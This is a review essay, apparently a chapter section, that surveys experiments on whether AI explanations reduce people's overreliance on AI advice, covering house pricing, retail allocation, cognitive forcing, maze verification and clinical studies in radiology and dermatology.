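Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to information overload. They suggest that users who are busy with a model's weights may not notice that a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the third experiment, participants had already priced every flat themselves, which gave them a chance to notice. In the fourth, participants saw a red message telling them to take the unusual layout into account, and they then corrected the model's price more, whether or not they could see its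 weights.

They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they set their own price. Those who could see the weights had guessed the inflated price fairly accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. Those who couldn't had guessed too low, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the odd layout. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and visible weights still did harm, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain the harm.

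In the first experiment, stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour. People with the visible two-input model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they did not follow it more. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment, but people still failed to correct the prediction for the three-bathroom flat.

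In the first two experiments, people shown the seemingly most informative combination, eight inputs with visible weights, did worst on ordinary flats. They were the least accurate at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from them and priced the flats least accurately. The researchers had not predicted this result, but it appeared in both experiments. The weights were still useful for finding faults in the model. The researchers had designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the weights and seeing where the model would go wrong.

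### A readable algorithm at a fashion company

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each store of a large fashion company. Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

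For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a simple algorithm they could read, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine-learning model they could not read, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and achieved better results. Overruling the simple algorithm led to emptier shelves and lower revenue.

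DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company to find out why. One reason, in their view, is "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, employees made up a story about how it had gone wrong and overruled it, believing they understood the causes better than they did. They had no basis for such a story with the unreadable model. The other reason is that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the unreadable model, and took this as a sign that it was sound.

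The second reason makes the first hard to establish. The two algorithms differed in whether staff could read them, in what data they used and in whether colleagues had worked on them. An employee who knew that only one algorithm took account of the coming holiday had a good reason to prefer that one, even if the researchers judged the two to perform about equally well. A cleaner test would give all employees identical recommendations and show the calculation to only some employees, as in the experiments with flats. Still, these were professionals making real decisions, and the study provides no evidence that people follow good advice more readily when they can see how it was produced.

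### Persuasion, overload or missing knowledge

These failures may occur because an explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, and people find an answer more convincing when they see reasons for it. This fits the results on beer reviews and LSAT questions. It also fits Bansal and colleagues' pilot test, in which explanations increased overreliance less if people also saw the words that pointed to the other answer.

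But people often don't follow an AI more when it gives reasons, so persuasion isn't the general rule. Zhang and colleagues found no increase. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions and found that people agreed with the AI in 56.6% of cases when they saw explanations about fairness and 58.9% when they saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tapestry's employees followed the readable algorithm less.

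Explanations may also make people more confident in their own judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and then after seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy did not improve. Since everyone saw the explanation last, a third look at the question could have caused the rise instead. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared separate groups and found no evidence that explanations raised confidence.

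The researchers attribute the result for the flats to overload, but two weights are not much to take in, and "distraction" may be a better word. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some direct evidence of distraction. Eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, though people did not accept more of the AI's advice. Highlighted words can distract in a similar way. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and only the praise is highlighted, a hurried reader may not reach the end.

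The warning message in the fourth flat experiment does not show whether distraction or persuasion was the cause, because it should reduce both. It drew attention to the bathrooms and also gave people a reason to doubt the price. To separate the two causes, researchers could show the weights only after participants had described the flat's layout in their own words. Participants would then know about the extra bathrooms, so if they still accepted the inflated price, distraction could not be the reason.

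A third possibility is that people lack the knowledge to judge whether the facts in a feature attribution deserved the weight they got. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. When participants overruled the AI, it was because they:

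- already had a strong view of the right answer
- saw that the explanation gave weight to something irrelevant or weighed it wrongly
- knew of some limitation that made the AI unreliable in that case

Each of these depends on something the participant knew or believed. Feature attributions made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, while explanations with examples made them less likely to and helped them do better than either people or the AI alone. The examples were two similar cases, shown with both the AI's answers and the true ones, so participants could see if the AI had failed on a case like this. The group was small, and nearly three-quarters described themselves as frequent or expert users of machine learning, so other people might do less well.

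Participants' lack of knowledge accounts well for the results of the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where participants were worse than the AI even on its weakest cases. It may also explain why book reviews were an exception in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so they were well placed to see that the highlighted words were misleading. Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that participants learned to distrust the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes, but the group without explanations saw the same mistakes.

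Yet people sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. One of the overpriced flats was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, though both groups presumably knew the same amount about bathrooms. Seeing the model's price pulled estimates upwards, and people who also saw its weights did worst. Knowledge did not reliably help at Tapestry either, where experienced employees used what they knew to overrule good advice.

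Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations fail because they describe the AI's reasoning when users need a way to check its answer. In 21 of the 29 earlier experimental results they list, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three others they did, but people did equally well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The remaining five all involved explanations that, in Fok and Weld's judgement, let people verify the answer. They made that judgement knowing the results, and both had worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the tally is better treated as a hypothesis than as a test. If they are right, a more faithful account of the model's reasoning would not have helped with the beer reviews, because the only way to check whether a review is positive is to read it.

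## Explanations that lead users to check the answer

An explanation can help people catch an AI's error only if they read it, and they often don't. Some researchers have therefore shifted from improving the content of explanations to finding ways to get people to use them.

### A few seconds per explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem by accident while comparing ways of presenting explanations. They asked people online to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, answering before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. Three groups saw feature attributions, either as highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text. A fourth group saw no explanation.

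The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably exaggerates how little people read, because the AI agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, and people looked least when it agreed with them. Across the 283 people in the analysis, final answers took about half as long (54%) when the AI agreed as when it disagreed. Answering quickly did not seem to reduce accuracy much. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases.

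Spending longer on an explanation did not reliably improve people's judgement. Participants took about four times as long over a text explanation as over a suggestion without one, and were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Overall, they switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. But people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched 76.7% and 73.3% of the time in the same two situations, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues found these patterns by exploring data they had collected for another purpose, and the last two figures come from a small subgroup.

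Users can also read the explanation instead of checking the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* suggests that this happened in its eye-tracking study. A planner who reads only the AI's reasons has no independent way to check them.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely judge each explanation on its merits. Careful thought takes effort, so people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it. Doctors sometimes use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues built three versions of it into an AI adviser. In the first, users had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.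 In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals online. They had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. For example, the AI's list of ingredients might leave out rice that was on the plate, so a user who compared the list with the photograph could catch the error.

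| Ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| The one the AI suggested | 64% | 48% | – |
| Another wrong one | 27% | 26% | – |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference: people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explanations shown immediately, compared with 42% without AI. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, these averages imply that when it was right, people did about five percentage points worse with forcing than with immediate explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also describes forcing as reducing overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

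It is also unclear whether forcing made people think harder about the explanations. Users who never clicked the button didn't see the advice, so it could not mislead them. The experiment had no group that got advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanations contributed anything.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated the forcing designs lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but those differences could be due to chance. The paper's claim that people dislike the designs that work best rests mainly on correlations. The more participants trusted or liked their version, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, but this may only mean that trusting people follow more bad advice.

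Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already do better at such tasks, but the share who removed the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The groups differed more clearly only when participants also had to find the best replacement. The first group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations, while the second rated the two about the same.

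Forcing designs do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### When checking is worth the effort

Besides forcing users to think before they accept an answer, researchers can make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people often choose to overrely on AI, accepting its answer when checking it would take more effort than it is worth. On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task.

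They tested the idea with mazes, whose difficulty is easy to vary. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for each correct exit and the AI is wrong one time in five. Catching every error is then worth an average of 10 cents a maze. Suppose also that solving a hard maze herself takes effort she values at 15 cents. Without an explanation, she is better off accepting the AI's answer. Checking a highlighted path takes 3 cents' worth of effort, and solving the one maze in five where she finds an error adds an average of 3 cents. Checking is now worthwhile, because it takes 6 cents' worth of effort and gains her 10 cents.

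| Situation | Effort of solving | Average effort of checking | Best choice when catching errors is worth 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, no explanation | 15 | – | Accept the AI's answer |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 15 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions | 15 | 14 + 3 = 17 | Accept the AI's answer |
| Easy maze, no explanation | 2 | – | Solve |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 2 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Check |

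In the easy maze, the explanation makes no difference to overreliance because she avoids the AI's errors with or without it. The example also shows a problem with more accurate AI. If the AI were right 98% of the time, catching its errors would be worth only 1 cent a maze, and she would stop checking even the highlighted paths in hard mazes. That is reasonable for her, but perhaps not for someone else who would suffer from the rare mistake.

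Most of the results fitted the account. In an experiment with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, but made no difference in the easiest, on a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but found none. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation at any difficulty. In another experiment, 114 people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when a correct exit earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

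The researchers also tried to make errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. In a final experiment, people could earn 100 credits working with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, which suggests that they valued saving effort.

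The same reasoning may be why people tend to skip explanations when the AI agrees with them. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If the participants' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed and 41% of those where they disagreed. An explanation is therefore less likely to reveal an error when the AI agrees. But people and AI tend to find the same cases hard, so agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right than this calculation suggests.

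Employers could also raise the reward for checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that paying people for independent decisions reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. But money may affect behaviour differently in jobs where mistakes already have serious consequences. The mazes are also unusual because some participants enjoyed solving them and every wrong answer came with an explanation that revealed the error.

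### Answers that a user can verify

A highlighted path is useful because it comes close to a proof. Fok and Weld compare mazes with NP-complete problems, which can take extremely long to solve although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. For example, it may take an enormous search to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection. The maze path allows only a partial check, because if it goes through a wall, there may still be a legal route to the same exit.

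On this view, the kind of explanation matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the user can verify the answer by reading one sentence. Highlighted praise in a film review looks similar on the screen, but it isn't enough to establish whether the reviewer liked the film.

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation of a single decision does not have to describe how the AI reached it. An AI could find the exit of a maze by a calculation nobody can read and then draw the path, which would be just as easy to check. An accurate account of the AI's reasoning can even mislead users, because an AI is sometimes right for a bad reason. A user who rejects the answer because the reasoning is bad may be rejecting a correct answer, and still has to solve the problem from scratch.

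An explanation may help even if it doesn't let users fully verify the answer. Fok and Weld suggest that a path covering 90% of the route might save enough effort to be useful. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on its wrong answers compared with no explanation, though less than complete solutions did.

Many decisions cannot be verified when they are made. For example, no explanation can prove that a loan applicant will repay. If the AI gives the same recommendation for two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied appropriately on the AI in only one case, although she had no way to tell the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead call her reliance appropriate if she follows the AI whenever it is more likely than she is to be right.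 Their definition is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because researchers must estimate how likely she and the AI each were to be right in such cases.

Their argument also implies that users may need explanations of the answers the AI did not choose. Suppose the task is to find the closest of three exits. A path to the AI's chosen exit shows that the exit is reachable but not that it is the closest. To check that, the user needs to see the shortest path to each exit.

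### Evidence in place of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which systems give people evidence for and against each option and usually don't recommend one. For a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, the system might mark three as plausible and let the doctor choose which to examine. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the signs for it, such as bleeding and scarring, and the signs against it, such as itching and a recent change of colour. She can then do the same for the other two.

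Miller argues that this suits the way experts work, since they think of a likely answer and then test it. Miller cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who settled on an early idea and looked for evidence against it made better decisions than those who clung to their first idea and those who kept an open mind about everything. Forcing designs do not support this kind of testing, because after the delay they still explain only the AI's own answer. Miller concedes that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. The proposal is meant for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about.

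*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The evidence was a weight for each feature of the house. For example, if 60% of high-priced houses have air conditioning and 20% of the others do, air conditioning is three times as common among high-priced houses. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio, which is positive when a feature supports an option and negative when the feature counts against it.

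| | Recommendation with its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three options, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the recommendation was enough to reduce agreement with wrong answers, but it also did harm when the AI was right. Showing the evidence for every option prevented most of that harm and took no more time. The error score, which also accounts for people's confidence, improved slightly but significantly.

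The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favoured the designs that reduced agreement with it. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, these designs would lead them to reject more additional correct answers than additional wrong ones. People also followed the evidence when it was misleading. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

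In a later experiment, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer per decision (48.5 seconds compared with 28.9).

The groups differed in how readily people said yes. Suppose one person spots 70% of the real themes and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones, while another spots 80% and wrongly accepts 30%. If half the themes are real, both are right 75% of the time, but the second person needs less evidence to say yes. Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered this threshold, most of all when they came with explanations. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working without AI.

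Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which could matter a great deal if saying yes means accusing a suspect. But people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of about 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and recommendations lowered that threshold by only 0.19 to 0.34. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed theme does more harm.

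An AI's recommendation may help people who have to decide quickly. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Providers made more correct decisions when an AI both summarized the patient's information and gave a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the two kinds of support did not differ significantly, and with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from the summary. The recommendation also came at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, so it may have helped partly by prompting them to reconsider.

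## Explanations for doctors

Doctors' training should help them judge an AI's reasons, and they have a strong motive to check those reasons because a mistake can harm a patient. Many researchers and regulators believe that doctors will not trust an AI that cannot explain itself. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of practising clinicians for evidence of this. It screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and included ten.

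| Effect on trust | What the clinicians saw or rated | Number of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | A simplified classifier for brain scans | 10 |
| Raised | Explainable AI compared with ordinary AI | 295 |
| Raised | Charts and text explaining predictions of antibiotic resistance | Not clearly reported |
| Raised | Highlighted regions in images of tissue | 31 |
| Raised | AI for reading X-rays and similar images | 86 |
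| None found | Marks on chest X-rays | 223 |
| None found | Knee images | 13 |
| None found | Three systems for predicting breast cancer | 2 |
| Mixed | Five kinds of explanation for cancer prescriptions | 24 |
| Mixed | Four kinds of explanation for chemotherapy prescriptions | 41 |

No study found that explanations simply lowered trust, but several of the positive results are weak. The survey of 295 physicians found that those who thought an AI's results were more explainable were also more inclined to trust it, but this is a correlation between two opinions. In the study of tissue images, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, but asking people this directly encourages them to agree. The study with 223 doctors compared X-rays with and without marks and found little or no effect on trust. Some of the negative results are just as weak, including one based on two physicians.

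According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, trust rose most when explanations were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, and complex or contradictory explanations could undermine it. In the chemotherapy study, clinicians found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds of explanation. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In the other prescribing study, some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, and others used explanations to confirm what they already thought.

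A later review covers far more studies, but many have the same weaknesses. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments. However, the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias, partly because they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Feature attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the AI, but the effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

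### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) reports an experiment on whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

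According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw nine cases: two without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers also showed 226 randomly chosen participants heat maps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced the AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem and ignore the prediction.

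| Change from 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, but Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. It was only slightly larger than the 1.5 points that heat maps added with the ordinary model. If heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more when the model was biased.

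The biased predictions did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions patients did not have. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may have seen the highlighted bones without realising what they meant. Viewers of a heat map also have to work out that bright collarbones stand for old age. A written explanation, such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80", would have been much easier to reject.

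The experiment took place online, so clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test. They might catch more errors on a ward, though they would also have less time to study a heat map. The result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model, because the researchers chose explanations they thought were obviously wrong.

### A marked region or a typical X-ray

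Jabbour and colleagues tested only one kind of explanation. In 2022, another experiment tested two kinds on 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two.

Half of the study used local explanations, which drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis. The other half used what the researchers called global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. These resemble example-based explanations, such as the selected X-rays that Rutgers showed radiologists in DARPA's programme. Radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so the explanations were probably better than a real system's.

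| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The boxes helped significantly when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians reached the wrong diagnosis about three times in four with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Physicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

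Two of the eight cases account for about half of the boxes' advantage, which shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7 without them. When the AI correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of physicians shown a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those shown a typical X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A box probably helps most with findings that are easy to overlook but easy to recognise once pointed out, because the doctor can check inside the box.

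The researchers also measured how quickly physicians moved towards the AI's answer, and treated fast agreement as a sign that they trusted it without checking. Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. Speed alone doesn't show that a doctor failed to check, because one who looks where the box points and sees a fracture will also agree quickly. Faster agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, because in those cases the box pointed to evidence for a false diagnosis.

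The experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation. The chest X-ray study in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues did compare advice with and without explanatory marks on the images, at least for correct advice. The marks made internal medicine and emergency physicians more accurate (p = 0.042), but the improvement for radiologists was not significant (p = 0.12). Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses.

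### Skin lesions and named features

A heat map or box shows a doctor where to look but not what the AI found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that shows both. It looks for features such as black dots at the edge of the lesion and grey patterns, which dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. If it detects at least two signs of melanoma, it gives that diagnosis, names the signs and outlines them on the image.

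The system learned from 3,611 images on which 14 dermatologists had marked such features. It uses the features it names to calculate its output, just as the Motional car uses the concepts on its display, but it can misidentify those features.

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians made diagnoses first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and an explanation. The accuracy figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians identified correctly.

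| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further (p = 0.34). Explanations led to a small but statistically significant increase in how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Clinicians also agreed more often with wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations, though that increase could be due to chance. Those with more experience examining lesions under magnification tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2).

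In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the average trust score rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 with explanations, and clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses rose from about 7.5 to 7.8, or around 3.5% in each case. The paper reports larger increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, apparently because it averages the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. For example, a rise from 4 to 8 counts as +100% and a fall from 8 to 4 as only −50%, so the two average out at +25% although the average score has not changed.

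Clinicians saw the explanations in the last phase, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's help, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same images again.

In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, explanations did improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% when its explanation was added (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. This result has the same weakness as the first, because the dermatologists again saw the images without explanations before seeing the same images with them.

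### The "false hope" argument

Before most of these experiments, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) challenged the belief that doctors need explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current methods cannot do what their supporters hope for individual patients. Explanations may help developers understand how a model behaves across many patients, but a doctor with one patient often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. They recommend that developers and hospitals concentrate on validation, which means testing the AI thoroughly on patients from where it was developed and from elsewhere.

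A heat map on a medical image can seem convincing because the doctor supplies the reason for it herself. Suppose a heat map highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the AI found it too. But the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that one knows how the AI works.

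Validation can find some faults without asking doctors to interpret anything. Suppose a hospital tests the age-biased model on 200 patients who do not have pneumonia, half of them aged 80 or over. If the model wrongly flags 60 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones, comparing the counts reveals the bias before any doctor uses the model. But someone has to think of comparing age groups, and a developer who had seen heat maps highlighting bones might think of it sooner.

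Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that every medical AI needs thorough testing, but call the choice between testing and explanation a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can ask for both. Trials often leave out the kinds of patients whom doctors treat in practice, and trial results can go out of date. Doctors who can see an AI's reasons may notice a failure that the trial missed. Developers can also use explanations to reject an implausible model before paying for a trial.

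Cinà and colleagues also argue that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images, because entries in a health record, unlike single pixels, have a clear meaning. If an AI's prediction depends mostly on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor may well be able to judge whether that is sensible. Some doctors do misread explanations, but Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers often misuse p-values too, and say the remedy is better training.

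Their strongest point is about health records, but doctors' behaviour does not yet support it. The chemotherapy study used such data, and explanations still did not help clinicians spot bad recommendations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite another experiment, on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

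Chanda and colleagues respond differently to Ghassemi and colleagues, by building systems that name the features they find. Naming the features solves the problem of not knowing what a highlighted region means, but neither of their experiments clearly shows that it makes dermatologists more accurate.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want thorough testing and think explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many patients. They disagree about whether doctors should see an explanation for each patient. For heat maps, the evidence favours Ghassemi and colleagues, since clinicians failed to notice even when a model was relying on the wrong part of the body. A box around a broken rib is easier to defend because it lets the doctor check the AI's answer, as a highlighted path did in the maze experiments.

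### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have not changed this picture much. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 images. The participants worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then with an added explanation that compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans.

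The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 with explanations as well, though the second drop was not significant. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimate. Explanations did not significantly change how much participants relied on the AI. Their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which could be chance. By the end of the study, they were significantly less comfortable with the idea of using such an AI at work.

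Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those whose estimates had improved, but the researchers could not use age, experience or attitudes to AI to predict whose estimates would improve. With only ten participants, they could have found only very strong predictors. The task was also unusual, since clinicians are not trained to estimate a fetus's age by eye.

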